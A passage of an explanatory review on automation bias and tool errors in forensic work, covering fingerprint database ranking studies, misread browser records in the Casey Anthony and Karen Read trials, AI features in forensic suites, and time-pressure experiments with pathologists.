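If the model is right, a good ranking helps a hurried examiner because the true match is usually first, where a quick comparison is least likely to miss it. But the examiner would be more likely to miss the few true matches that AFIS ranks lower.

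However, the researchers recorded how long each comparison took but did not control the time. An examiner may call a badly smudged print inconclusive after 20 seconds, in which case the poor print caused both the short time and the miss. The conclusion can also affect the time, because an examiner has to find and confirm many agreeing features to identify a finger, whereas one apparent difference may be enough to exclude it. Correct answers on true matches would then take longer even if nobody had hurried. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that they found a correlation and cannot say that more time would have prevented the errors. Testing that would require an experiment that assigns examiners short and long time limits for the same prints.

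Dror and Wertheim also couldn't tell where an examiner looked, because they had only the times and the conclusions. An examiner can spend three minutes on the wrong part of a print. Eye-tracking can distinguish this from a glance at the right part. A list of fingerprint research from Noblis, an American research organisation, includes a 2021 study by Busey and colleagues that used eye-tracking to examine missed identifications.

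### Wrong identifications near the top

The examiners wrongly identified someone 49 times in the 55,200 comparisons. In 37 of those cases, they had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match, which they knew could not be right. Dror and Wertheim thought these were probably clerical slips, such as double-clicking a button, and repeated their analysis with the remaining 12. But they were reluctant to dismiss the 37 altogether, since a candidate's place on the list might itself lead a bored examiner to pay less attention and click the wrong button.

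The rate of wrong identifications is either 0.09% or 0.02% of comparisons. Both figures understate the risk for a whole search, because an examiner makes 10 or 20 comparisons for each latent print. Twelve wrong identifications in 3,680 lists is about one for every 300 lists.

The wrong identifications clustered in the first two places, whether or not the possible slips are counted. Among all 49, each step down a ten-candidate list reduced the odds of a wrong identification by about a third. This may be because the higher candidates looked more like the latent print, since AFIS had sorted them that way. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred on lists where the true match, presumably a better likeness, was further down. Four such errors occurred on the 20-candidate lists, all in first or second place.

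This reply is weaker than it sounds. An examiner can find a wrong print convincing because it is similar, and then miss the right one because the latent print is poor. The numbers are also very small. Without the possible slips, no such errors remain on the 20-candidate lists. On the ten-candidate lists, the pattern was not statistically significant with or without the slips.

Their second experiment gives somewhat better evidence because the researchers shuffled some of the lists, so that a print's place no longer depended on its similarity. The 31 wrong identifications still clustered at the top of the lists. Wrong identifications were more likely on shuffled ten-candidate lists, but shuffling made no significant difference on 20-candidate lists. The researchers did not analyze the shuffled lists separately, so similarity may still explain part of the clustering.

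Most of these results could be explained by examiners needing slightly less evidence to accept the first candidate than the eighth. They would then miss fewer true matches at the top of the list and accept more false ones there. How much this matters depends on how often AFIS puts the right person first and, when it doesn't, on how closely the wrong person's print resembles the one being searched.

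### When the scores change

Dror and Wertheim write in their summary that the scores of matching prints did not affect examiners, but the results of their second and third experiments are less clear.

In the second experiment, which used new prints, the researchers raised the high scores and lowered the low ones on some lists. This made no significant difference to how often examiners missed a true match. Shuffling the lists raised the odds of a miss by almost half and widened the gap between quick and slow comparisons. In the fitted model, an examiner who spent 30 seconds on a true match missed it about a third of the time in the original order and 53% of the time after shuffling. At two minutes, the figures were 25% and 29%. This agrees with the first experiment, but it does not isolate the effect of rank, because shuffled true matches also appeared beside lower scores.

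Examiners also missed fewer true matches when the scores were high, and their accuracy on these matches depended less on how long they looked. The researchers suggest, contradicting their own summary, that examiners were deferring to the score. Another explanation is that clear prints tend to get high scores and are easy to match.

The third experiment varied rank and scores together, and its results on the central question were nearly the reverse of the first experiment's. A true match's position had no significant effect on how long examiners looked at it, but they spent longer on candidates with higher scores. Neither position nor the spread of scores affected misses on its own. The researchers did find effects with a more complicated model, built by removing terms one at a time, but some were the opposite of what would be expected. Under certain conditions, longer comparisons went with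 more errors.

The project's best-known result, that examiners spent extra time on the top candidate, appeared in one experiment but not in another. The first experiment deserves more weight because it changed only one thing and compared examiners with themselves. The third analysis seems to have pooled all examiners' comparisons, so differences between slow and fast examiners could have hidden an effect. Even so, it is too early to say that examiners respond to rank and ignore scores.

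*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports a 2025 experiment in which the psychologists Stewart and Kukucka directly tested the effect of confidence scores on 149 lay volunteers. Each volunteer compared an image of a robber with three innocent candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers had no time limit. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, they rated the face with the top score 4.21 on average, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20.

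The scores did not affect whom the volunteers accused. Of the 110 who picked a candidate, 34.5% chose the one with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest. The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but did not lead more of them to the wrong person, so Stewart and Kukucka go beyond their result when they say that automation bias impeded the search.

The match scores may have been too close together to have a larger effect, since even 84 sounds like a strong match. Many volunteers were also inattentive, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a simple check of what they had seen. Biographical details had more influence in the other task, where 51% of those who picked someone chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes. Stewart and Kukucka warn against comparing the tasks too closely, because one used white faces and the other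 black faces.

More worryingly, 74% of volunteers in the score task identified an innocent man when they could have answered "none of them". Seeing a list may have been enough to make them think the robber was on it. Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices, but Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30% for professionals in simulated searches.

### Longer lists

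Face search systems can return dozens or hundreds of candidates. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2018 study by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson as evidence that longer lists make identification less accurate. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also includes more lookalikes and leaves the examiner less time for each candidate.

In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, fingerprint examiners spent less time on a true match when the list had 20 candidates than when it had 10. But they did not miss more true matches on the longer lists in any of the three experiments. Ten extra fingerprints may be too few to reduce accuracy the way a hundred extra faces can.

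### Why larger databases contain more look-alikes

The larger the database, the likelier it is to contain close non-matches for AFIS to find. Let *q* be the chance that a finger chosen at random from other people looks dangerously similar to a particular latent print, and let *N* be the number of such fingers in the database. If the fingers are independent, the chance of at least one look-alike is

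1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Suppose the chance that another person's finger looks dangerously similar to a certain smudged print is one in ten million. If detectives compare the print with the ten fingers of one innocent suspect, the chance of at least one look-alike is one in a million. In a database the size of Dror and Wertheim's, with about 30,000 fingers, the chance is 0.3%. In one the size of NIST's, with about 16 million fingers, it is 80%.

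AFIS tends to rank a similar print from another person at or near the top of the candidate list. If the person who left the print is not in the database, the first candidate is likely to be the wrong person whose print an examiner could most easily mistake for a match.

Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, tried to identify the parts of the skin most likely to produce misleading look-alikes. Ten experts with experience of finding close non-matches drew up a list that included deltas (the triangular areas where ridge systems meet) and groups of ridge endings that point the same way. They also looked for small ambiguous features, like one that may have misled examiners in the Mayfield case. The team then collected about 5,500 marks from 100 donors and searched several AFIS databases for look-alikes. This gave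 researchers and trainers a library of marks whose true sources are known.

An examiner could guard against look-alikes by requiring more agreement between prints when the candidate came from AFIS than when detectives found the suspect another way. Dror and Wertheim found no guidance on this from the professional bodies or from dozens of laboratories they examined. A stricter standard for AFIS candidates would also be hard to enforce, since Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) found that examiners differ partly because each has an implicit threshold for a decision, and *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes examiners' standard criteria as limited.

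### How often examiners accept the wrong print

Close non-matches have produced high error rates. Eldridge and colleagues describe a study by Koehler and Liu, who put two close non-matches into mandatory proficiency tests for examiners from 125 Chinese agencies. The false-positive rate was 15.9% on one pair and 28.1% on the other. In two earlier studies that used the first pair, 11 of 124 examiners and 3 of 29 wrongly called it a match. The errors in these three separate groups, at rates between about 9% and 16%, suggest that the pair itself is deceptive and that weak participants were not the only cause of the high rate.

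Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They gave 156 practising examiners pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's national system and collected 14,224 responses. Examiners made a wrong identification in 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs. One participant made most of these errors, and no two examiners made the same one. On matching pairs, examiners made a correct identification in 62.6% of responses and a wrong exclusion in 4.2%. In the rest, they called the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable.

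To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, so a rate of 0.2% is only about 23 wrong identifications. Without the one error-prone participant, the rate would be roughly 0.1% or lower.

Koehler and Liu's figures are more than 50 times higher, but the studies are compatible because they used different kinds of pairs. Koehler and Liu chose two pairs they expected to be deceptive, while Hicklin and colleagues used 151 non-matching pairs, and a typical one was probably much easier. If one non-matching pair in 100 is close enough to fool 20% of examiners, and the others fool nobody, the overall false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. So even when the overall rate is low, a suspect whose print is a close non-match faces a much higher risk of being wrongly identified.

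A 2012 study by Langenburg and colleagues, which Eldridge and colleagues also describe, falls between these extremes. It included five close non-matches from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images, and its 158 experts had a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Close non-matches vary in how close they are, so they may not have a single error rate.

Hicklin and colleagues compared their results with those of a similar 2009 study, which used an older and less powerful FBI system. They found no increase in wrong identifications, although the new system returns closer non-matches. The researchers suggest that precautions adopted by some agencies for these searches may have offset the added risk. But their participants had answered a public invitation (*Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022*, 2023) and knew they were being tested. They also judged separate pairs of prints in a fixed order,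 so the study tested how well they resisted look-alikes without testing how a ranking would affect them.

### Blind tests in Houston

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from the American forensic statistics centre CSAFE, summarises blind tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Over two years, quality staff mixed 144 test cases, containing 376 prints, into examiners' normal work. Examiners carried out the whole process, deciding whether each print was good enough to search, running searches in AFIS and judging the candidates. They made no false identifications.

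A result of zero in 376 prints is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. It therefore doesn't show that the Houston examiners were better than those in the larger study, or that they would have judged Koehler and Liu's pairs correctly. Examiners in general also tend to be cautious. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a palm-print study with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%, and finds the same preference for avoiding wrong identifications across studies.

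Misses were much more common in Houston. Examiners found no match for 41% of the test prints, although the right person was in the database. The rate was 28% for good prints and 52% for the worst. AFIS put the correct source among the top ten candidates 41.7% of the time, far less often than the best programs do on NIST's prints.

AFIS had returned the correct candidate in only two of these roughly 150 misses, so examiners were responsible for very few of them. Dror and Wertheim's examiners, by contrast, missed 27% of the true matches on their lists. The difference is probably largely due to how the matches got onto the lists. In Houston, a true match appeared only if AFIS could find it, which favours clear prints. Dror and Wertheim inserted theirs by hand and deliberately used poor prints, so their examiners saw difficult matches that a real search might never have returned. Their 27% is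 therefore a poor estimate of how often examiners overlook the right person on an ordinary list.

Some examiners want laboratories to shuffle candidates and hide their scores, which might help examiners notice a true match ranked eighth. These changes would not have prevented most of the Houston misses, because the right person was not among the candidates.

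## How digital forensic software presents findings, and where checking stops

A fingerprint examiner can compare a latent print and a candidate side by side, but an examiner reading a phone report sees only the tool's finished result, such as a line listing a web search and a time. To find out what that result is based on, the examiner has to open other files. Evidence about errors in these results comes mainly from tool tests and court cases, which show which errors occur but very little about how often examiners catch them.

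### One search, from stored bytes to a timeline

In *An abstract model for digital forensic analysis tools*, Hargreaves, Nelson and Casey (2024) used the documentation of three forensic programs (Autopsy, AXIOM and X-Ways) to work out the stages such tools go through. For each stage, they listed what it depends on from earlier stages and which errors can arise there. They did not examine the programs' code, so a particular product may work differently.

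Suppose someone searches the web on a laptop for "last train to Leeds", and an examiner later finds the line "Web search, last train to Leeds, 23:14" in a report. To produce that line, the tool first had to find the browser's files. A disk has one or more partitions, each with a file system that records where each file's contents are. If the tool overlooks a deleted partition or doesn't recognise its file system, the files in it are left out of the later stages of processing. An examiner can compare the total size of the listed partitions with the size of the disk, then look at the raw contents of any unexplained space. Phone examinations often start from a backup instead, in which case the examiner needs to know what the backup leaves out.

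Next, the tool has to recognise the browser's history file as a database and read it correctly. Many browsers and phone apps use a format called SQLite, which often puts changes in a separate file, the write-ahead log, before copying them to the main database. The log can contain deleted entries as well as new ones that SQLite has not yet copied, so a tool that marks everything in the log as deleted will mislabel some of them. The examiner can open both files in a database viewer and find the row that the line in the report came from.

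That row is a set of values, such as a web address, a page title and a visit count. The tool has to match each value to the right field and the right page. If it gives one page another page's visit count, the resulting line looks normal, and an examiner can find the mistake only by checking the row itself.

Tools also have to convert times, which programs usually store as numbers, such as the seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time (UTC). The tool has to use the correct unit and starting date, then apply the right time zone and any daylight saving. Hargreaves and colleagues describe an error in which a tool shows the times in a log according to the clock settings of the examiner's own computer. To check a time, an examiner needs the stored number and has to convert it independently.

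Zdziarski, who researches iPhone forensics, found at least two tools that misreported one kind of date by up to 26 hours or more. The dates came from an iPhone database of daily app use, which stored each date as the number of whole days since the start of 1970, in universal time. Any use of an app on 29 January 2022, for example, would be stored as 19,021, with no time of day. A tool that converts that number into a full date and time will get midnight universal time, which in Boston is 7 p.m. on 28 January.

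Then the tool adds a label. For example, a rule may classify any address that begins in a certain way as a "web search". When developers change how the browser stores data, an outdated rule can miss searches, create false ones or attach the wrong details. An examiner can read the rule if the vendor discloses it. Otherwise, the examiner can repeat the action on a test device with the same software and see what the device records.

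Finally, the tool places the search on a timeline with events from other files, and may merge small traces into one event. Plugging in a USB stick leaves several traces, which a tool can combine as "USB stick connected". If the rule for combining them is too loose, the timeline will include an event that never happened. The examiner would have to open the separate traces to find out.

Most errors in digital forensic tools are systematic, according to a guide from the standards body ASTM that Hargreaves and colleagues cite. A tool that misreads a field will misread it on every device with the same software version, so running the tool again won't reveal the error. This makes a careful check more valuable, because an examiner who works out what a field means can use the answer in later cases.

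Hargreaves and colleagues used a small test disk to show how an early error affects later results. The disk had three ordinary partitions and a deleted fourth. The deleted partition held two files, missedme.txt and first.txt, and a third file had overwritten first.txt. One forensic tool found the deleted partition, listed its files and warned that the contents shown for first.txt might not be the original ones. A second forensic tool missed the partition and so listed none of its files. A data recovery program listed first.txt but showed the contents of the file that had overwritten it, without a warning.

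An examiner looking only at the second tool's file list could not have told why the files were missing. The partition list, produced one stage earlier, made the reason obvious. One disk and three programs are too few to give an error rate, but they show that the best place to look for a mistake may be an earlier stage than the one where it appears.

### The 84 visits in the Casey Anthony case

In 2008, Florida prosecutors charged Casey Anthony with murdering her two-year-old daughter, Caylee. To argue premeditation, they relied partly on a record of web browsing about chloroform that an examiner at the sheriff's office had recovered from the family computer. ABC7's *Testimony in Casey Anthony trial focuses on web searches* reported that in June 2011 the software developer John Bradley told jurors someone had searched a website for "chloroform" 84 times.

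The sheriff's office made two reports on the same browser history, one with a program called NetAnalysis in August 2008 and the other with Bradley's program, CacheBack, in December 2009, according to Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*. The first report showed one visit to the chloroform page, while the second showed 84.

Craig Wilson, who develops NetAnalysis, obtained the history file after the trial and decoded the two relevant records by hand, as described in Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011). The file used Mork, an old Firefox format that stores a visit count only when a page has been visited at least twice. All times in the table are local times on 21 March 2008.

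| | Stored record for MySpace | Stored record for the chloroform page | CacheBack's line for the chloroform page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 84 | No count, which means 1 | 84 |
| Last visit | 3:16:13 p.m. | 3:16:34 p.m. | 3:16:13 p.m. |

Both values in the last column belong to the MySpace record, which CacheBack did not list separately. Most likely, the program merged two neighbouring records and gave the chloroform page the MySpace page's count and time. The chloroform record's first-visit and last-visit fields also pointed to the same stored time, which confirms a single visit.

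Wilson sells a competing product, so he had an interest in the answer. However, he published the stored values, so readers can follow the decoding, and Bradley came to the same conclusion. ABA Journal's *Expert* reports that Bradley redesigned CacheBack after testifying and then found only one visit.

By Wilson's account of the testimony, the examiner used a second program, CacheBack, to show local time in the report, because the 2008 version of NetAnalysis could not adjust for daylight saving. CacheBack at first recovered nothing from the file. After Bradley worked on the program for a few nights, it recovered 8,557 records, 320 fewer than NetAnalysis. That shortfall was a warning that the repaired program was not reading the whole file. Any examiner who opened the chloroform record or compared the two reports line by line would have had reason to doubt the figure of 84.

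The defence made the comparison. Bradley learned of the NetAnalysis result while he was giving evidence. According to the prosecutors' statement, summarised in ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues*, Bradley contacted them on 23 June and recommended using the other program. On 27 June the prosecutors and the defence agreed that there had been one visit. The defence questioned the examiner about the discrepancy in front of the jury on 1 July, and the jury acquitted Anthony of murder four days later.

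Bradley complained that nobody had told jurors about the error he reported. Prosecutors replied that the defence knew about the problem and had used it at trial. Both accounts can be true, since jurors could hear a lawyer attack the figure without hearing the prosecution withdraw it. The sheriff's office, however, had held the correct count for almost three years.

### A search time that belonged to a browser tab

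The dispute in the Karen Read trials was about what a timestamp meant. Massachusetts prosecutors accused Read of hitting her boyfriend, the Boston police officer John O'Keefe, with her car and leaving him in the snow on 29 January 2022. Jennifer McCabe was with Read when Read found him at about 6 a.m. McCabe said that Read then asked her to look up how long it takes to die in the cold, and one of the searches McCabe typed was "hos long to die in cold".

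A report from the forensic software company Cellebrite gave the time of this search as 2:27 a.m. and marked it as deleted. If the time was right, McCabe was asking about hypothermia more than three hours before anyone found O'Keefe. Read's lawyers said that the police and others had framed her, and at the first trial one of the lawyers confronted McCabe with the phone data (WBUR, 2024). The defence's examiner, Richard Green, testified that the search took place at 2:27.

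Two prosecution experts disputed the time the report gave for McCabe's search. Ian Whiffin, who works for Cellebrite, testified that McCabe had opened a tab in the Safari browser at about 2:27 and used it for youth sports websites. According to Patkin's *Karen Read murder trial* (2025), he put her two searches about dying in the cold at 6:23 and 6:24. McCabe made both searches in that same tab, and the report paired the last one with the tab's stored time, which was when she had brought the tab into focus much earlier.

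The column heading made the mistake easy to make. According to WHDH (2025), Whiffin told the court that the name "last viewed time" suggested something the field did not record. He showed the jury that the time did not change when he made further searches in a tab. Jessica Hyde, an independent examiner, described the field slightly differently. Boston 25 News quotes her as saying that it gave the time when the user moved the tab to the background or opened it for the first time. Neither examiner described it as the time of the search.

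After a state trooper and Green each asked Whiffin about the search, he found the answer by recreating the data on test phones, according to another Boston 25 News report on his testimony. He said his tests led Cellebrite to remove the timestamp from its software in 2023.

An examiner could have noticed a problem without test phones. Hyde testified that the search had left several artefacts on McCabe's phone and that only one carried the 2:27 time, according to Patkin's *Karen Read trial jurors hear from digital expert* (2025). Comparing the artefacts would have revealed the conflict, but not its cause. In an earlier report, Hyde had called the reason for the 2:27 time "unknown" and noted that the time was inconsistent with the others for the same search. Read's lawyer pressed her on that word, but it was sensible at that stage and much safer than repeating the label.

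The "deleted" mark had a similar explanation. The search was in a write-ahead log, and Hyde said nobody could infer a deletion from that alone. Whiffin thought the pages had never finished loading, so Safari had not entered them in its history and McCabe had nothing there to delete.

According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2025), Whiffin also acknowledged that another company's analysis gave the earlier time. This agreement seems to support the defence, but it means little if both programs misinterpreted the same field in the same way.

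The evidence better supports the 6:24 account. Whiffin has a commercial tie to Cellebrite, but he concedes that the company's own label was misleading, and anyone with a suitable phone can repeat his test. *Commonwealth v. Karen Read*, an archive of the transcripts, records a mistrial in 2024 and, in 2025, an acquittal on the charges related to O'Keefe's death and a conviction for drink-driving. The verdicts do not settle which account is right, because jurors could have reached them whatever they thought of the search.

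The same trial had a smaller dispute of this kind. Green had testified that O'Keefe's phone showed three different times for the same data, up to three minutes apart. Whiffin attributed this to one forensic program, which displayed three kinds of time value from the phone's power log in neighbouring columns. He said it would be "really bad" for an examiner to treat all of them as accurate clock times.

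### What the tool did not read

In both of those disputes, the examiners could question a line in a report, but an omission leaves no line to question. Forensic tools can interpret only the apps and file formats that their developers have added, and people use many others. If a suspect's messages are in an unsupported app, the report will contain no messages from it, just as if the suspect had never sent any. A colleague who reviews only the report cannot tell the difference either.

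Hargreaves and colleagues count missing support for a known file system as an error, though they admit this is debatable. A vendor could fairly reply that no program can read everything, but the examiner needs the tool to show what it left unread. An examiner can compare the apps installed on a phone with those in the report, and look for large databases that the tool listed as files but did not interpret. Some tools also search unread areas for the characteristic beginnings and endings of files. If this search finds photographs in supposedly empty space, the tool has probably overlooked a partition.

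The Anthony case also included an omission far larger than the chloroform error. Two months before the trial, prosecutors asked the sheriff's office what the family computer had been used for on 16 June 2008, the day Caylee died. They received a spreadsheet with 17 Internet Explorer entries for that day. After the trial, ClickOrlando's *Cops, prosecutors botched Casey Anthony evidence* (2012) revealed that the spreadsheet had left out 1,247 Firefox entries. One was a search that afternoon for "fool-proof suffication".

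Investigators already knew that Anthony preferred Firefox, but had struggled to decode its records. Later, a retired engineer extracted more than 35,000 browsing records from the computer's history files in under two hours, using free software available since 2004. Reading through the entries for 16 June took another 15 to 20 minutes. The prosecutors' request came late, but the work would have fitted easily into the time left. A likelier explanation for missing the Firefox records is that the spreadsheet seemed to answer the request. It contained the right date and some plausible activity, and apparently nothing on it showed that it covered the wrong browser.

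The sheriff's office said nobody had asked its examiner to search for "suffocation". Such a search might have failed anyway, because the user had misspelt the word and the office had not extracted the Firefox records. It is also unclear what the missing entry would have proved, since Anthony's lawyer had found it before the trial and was ready to argue that her father made the search while contemplating suicide. The lawyer also placed the search an hour earlier, but ClickOrlando found phone records that supported the later time and pointed to Anthony. The prosecutors and the sheriff's office agreed that nobody could be certain whether the missing entry would have changed the verdict.

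### What the examiner sees first

A phone or laptop may hold hundreds of thousands of items, so a forensic tool has to start by showing only some of them. It may group items under headings such as "web searches" and "contacts", or show pictures in a gallery and locations on a map. These views save a lot of work, but they also mean that an examiner with a few hours will probably start with the items the tool could categorise, and may never reach a file that it listed only by name.

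Filters narrow the selection further. If someone wrongly adds a file to a list of known harmless files, the tool hides it from every examiner who uses the list. Keyword searches depend on an index, and its settings determine which alphabets it covers and which characters it treats as the end of a word. Few readers of a report see these settings. If the index has split a name in two, a search for that name may return no hits even though the name is in the data.

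Reports can also omit the filters an examiner applied on screen. Suppose an examiner limits a list of messages to January and exports it. An investigator reading it could conclude that the suspect sent nothing in December. Hargreaves and colleagues recommend that tools export the details of any filter along with the list, which would prevent this misunderstanding with almost no effort.

Maps can also mislead because a point on a map looks like a place someone visited. An Apple forensics blogger at mac4n6 checked a table of 1,000 location records on a personal device. Many of the places were familiar, but the blogger had never been to others. One record put the device in Las Vegas on a day when the blogger was somewhere else. An examiner working on a stranger's phone could not have checked the records against memory.

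Two examiners can also notice different amounts in the same data. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested this in 2021 by giving 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file. Some received no extra information about the case, while others received information suggesting that the suspect was guilty or innocent. Those whose information suggested innocence reported the fewest traces. Even examiners who received the same information differed considerably in what they observed and concluded.

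The study's participants were working examiners, which makes the result more relevant than most experiments on bias. The study measured their observations and judgements but did not test tool design, so it can't show whether a different default view or category would have made them more consistent. It does show that digital examiners don't simply record what is there. If case information can change which traces an examiner reports, the arrangement of the screen could plausibly do so too. Testing that would require a separate experiment using the same evidence file in two different layouts.

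### AI functions

Forensic suites have used AI to sort pictures for some years, and later versions also flag text, such as messages that resemble grooming. Hargreaves and colleagues point out that these functions produce uncertain results and should show how uncertain they are. The vendor or examiner also has to choose the confidence threshold at which the tool flags an item.

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. A phone holds 40,000 pictures, 40 of which show a gun. At a low threshold, the classifier flags 90% of the gun pictures and 1% of the others, so 36 of about 436 flagged pictures are correct. At a higher threshold, it flags 70% of the gun pictures and 0.1% of the others, so 28 of about 68 are correct. The higher threshold seems much better to a busy examiner, because about two in five flagged pictures are correct instead of one in twelve. But it misses 12 gun pictures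 instead of 4, and the examiner has no reason to look for them among the 39,932 unflagged pictures.

A chat summary is harder to check than a flagged picture, which the examiner can just look at. Suppose a tool condenses 6,000 messages into a paragraph that includes the sentence "They agreed to meet on Friday". If the sentence links to the messages behind it, an examiner can check in a minute whether they agreed or one of them merely suggested it. Without a link, the examiner would have to search the conversation, and may well decide instead that the summary is probably right. Even perfect links cover only what the summary includes, so they won't lead the examiner to a message the model left out, such as one in which the suspect cancelled the meeting.

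When a forensic tool answers questions about the evidence, a negative answer is harder to check than a positive one. If an examiner asks whether the suspect ever contacted a certain person, the tool can support a yes by citing the message, but a no has no source record to open. The contact may never have taken place, or it may have taken place in an app the tool does not support. To check the answer, the examiner would need to know which apps the tool had read, whether it had covered deleted messages, and what names or numbers it had searched for.

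An AI agent, which chooses and carries out steps by itself, could make the same kind of omission much earlier. It might extract the Internet Explorer history, find entries for the right day and move on, as the investigators did in the Anthony case. An examiner could catch this from a log of the agent's steps, but only if the log also listed the available data that the agent had not opened.

Independent error rates for these newer functions in current forensic suites are hard to find. Results for a general-purpose model would not be a good substitute, because the model in a forensic suite depends on earlier stages to find and decode the messages, and even a better model can't summarise messages that the tool never extracted. Models also change quickly, so an error rate measured two years ago could be too high for the current version and still not show how reliable the extraction is. For image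 labels and flagged text, Hargreaves and colleagues want tools to export each item with its label and confidence. They also propose more broadly that tools export the result of every stage. This would suit summaries and answers as well, because an examiner could see whether a mistake came from the model or from the data it received.

### How often examiners open the source

No published study appears to have measured how often examiners open the record behind a line in a forensic tool, whether a person or an AI function selected that line. The Anthony and Read cases are not a sound basis for an estimate. They became famous because the error came out, and defence lawyers seldom have the money or expertise to examine an ordinary case so closely.

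Examiners can't open everything. The Firefox history file in the Anthony case alone contained about 9,000 records. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 300 hours. An examiner with six hours could check 180, or 2%, leaving no time for the rest of the computer. Critics of "push-button forensics" object to examiners who run a tool and hand over its report, but even a conscientious examiner has to accept most of the lines unread.

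Examiners still have to choose which lines to check. In both trials that choice should have been easy, because so much depended on a single number. An examiner who had spent half an hour on the record that suggested premeditation, or on the one that put a search at 2:27, would have had a good chance of finding that something was wrong. The choice is harder when the important line does not stand out, or when nobody knows until the trial that it will be important. Investigators seized the file containing the 16 June search in 2008, but prosecutors did not ask about that day until 2011.

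In *Amicus Brief in Pennsylvania v. Green*, Koepke, Dada and Weil called for phone-forensics tools to keep audit logs, mainly so that judges and defence lawyers could see whether a search stayed within its warrant. The same logs would show which source records an examiner opened before signing a report, and for how long, but not whether the examiner understood those records. Green, after all, had looked closely enough at the 2:27 time to ask Cellebrite whether it was accurate.

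## Experiments on time pressure and machine advice in other professions

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned short or long deadlines to working forensic examiners using a fallible tool. Dror and Wertheim altered a tool's output but let examiners work at their own pace. The closest substitute is an experiment on pathologists, who also judge images in their work.

Researchers have tested examiners under time limits, but without giving them machine advice. Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, showed 20 Australian fingerprint experts pairs of prints for either 2 or 60 seconds, assigning the pairs at random. The extra time raised accuracy by 19.5% for the experts and 6.8% for untrained students. Even after two seconds, the experts were much better than the students at telling apart similar prints from different people. In *Collective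 intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, 36 experts had 20 seconds per pair and wrongly matched 8.5% of the pairs that came from different fingers, compared with 50% for novices. UNSW (2015) reported that forensic face examiners' advantage over other people was greatest when they could study the images for longer.

Short viewing times therefore make examiners less accurate, at least when the limit is as extreme as two seconds. Neither these experiments nor the scarce research on stress in general can show whether a hurried examiner would rely more on a machine's answer. *The possible impact of stress on forensic decision-making* (Almazrouei, Dror and Morgan, 2023) describes its study as exploratory and notes how little work there was on forensic experts.

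### Two accounts of what a deadline does

Psychologists often explain quick decisions with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person adds up evidence until one answer is far enough ahead. Under time pressure, the person settles for a smaller lead. Machine advice can give one answer a lead before the person starts weighing the evidence, and this initial lead influences the decision more when the person requires a smaller lead to decide.

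Suppose each piece of evidence has a two-in-three chance of favouring the right answer. A patient examiner waits until one answer leads by five pieces, and a hurried examiner until it leads by two. The machine's advice counts as one piece, already in hand at the start. If *N* is the lead the examiner requires and *i* is the number of steps between the starting point and the wrong answer, the chance of a wrong conclusion is

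(0.5^*i* − 0.5^(2*N*)) / (1 − 0.5^(2*N*)).

Without advice, *i* equals *N*. Wrong advice reduces it by one and right advice increases it by one.

| | Error rate without advice | Error rate with right advice | Error rate with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient examiner (lead of five) | 3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Hurried examiner (lead of two) | 20% | 7% | 47% |

Wrong advice adds 3 percentage points to the patient examiner's error rate and 27 to the hurried examiner's. Right advice also helps the hurried examiner more. In this example, both examiners make fewer errors overall with the advice if the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time.

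According to workload accounts, attention is limited, so someone with too much to do has to drop some checks, and the obvious choices are those that seem least likely to find anything. If a tool has been right all week, the person checks its output less. If the tool has a poor reputation, they may keep checking its output or ignore its advice altogether, since reading advice also takes time.

Both accounts predict more commission errors under a deadline, but in different cases. If examiners settle for less evidence before deciding, they should accept wrong candidates mainly when the prints are hard to tell apart. If they skip whole checks, they may accept even an obviously wrong result from a trusted tool, because they never compare it with anything.

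An evidence-accumulation model of omission errors predicts that examiners will give up sooner if they treat an empty search result as a sign that nothing is there. A workload account predicts that they will skip unflagged material entirely because it seems the least promising place to spend time. A log of the examiner's actions could help distinguish the two. With ten candidates, for example, somewhat shorter looks at all of them would fit evidence accumulation, while a normal look at the first and none at the rest would fit workload.

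### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Three papers report on the same pathology experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) gave the first results. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the data to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis of automation bias.

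The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Pathologists do this routinely because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. They usually estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

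Each participant made estimates for all 20 images alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI program's estimates on the screen. The program also marked the cells it had detected. It was a real program, very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

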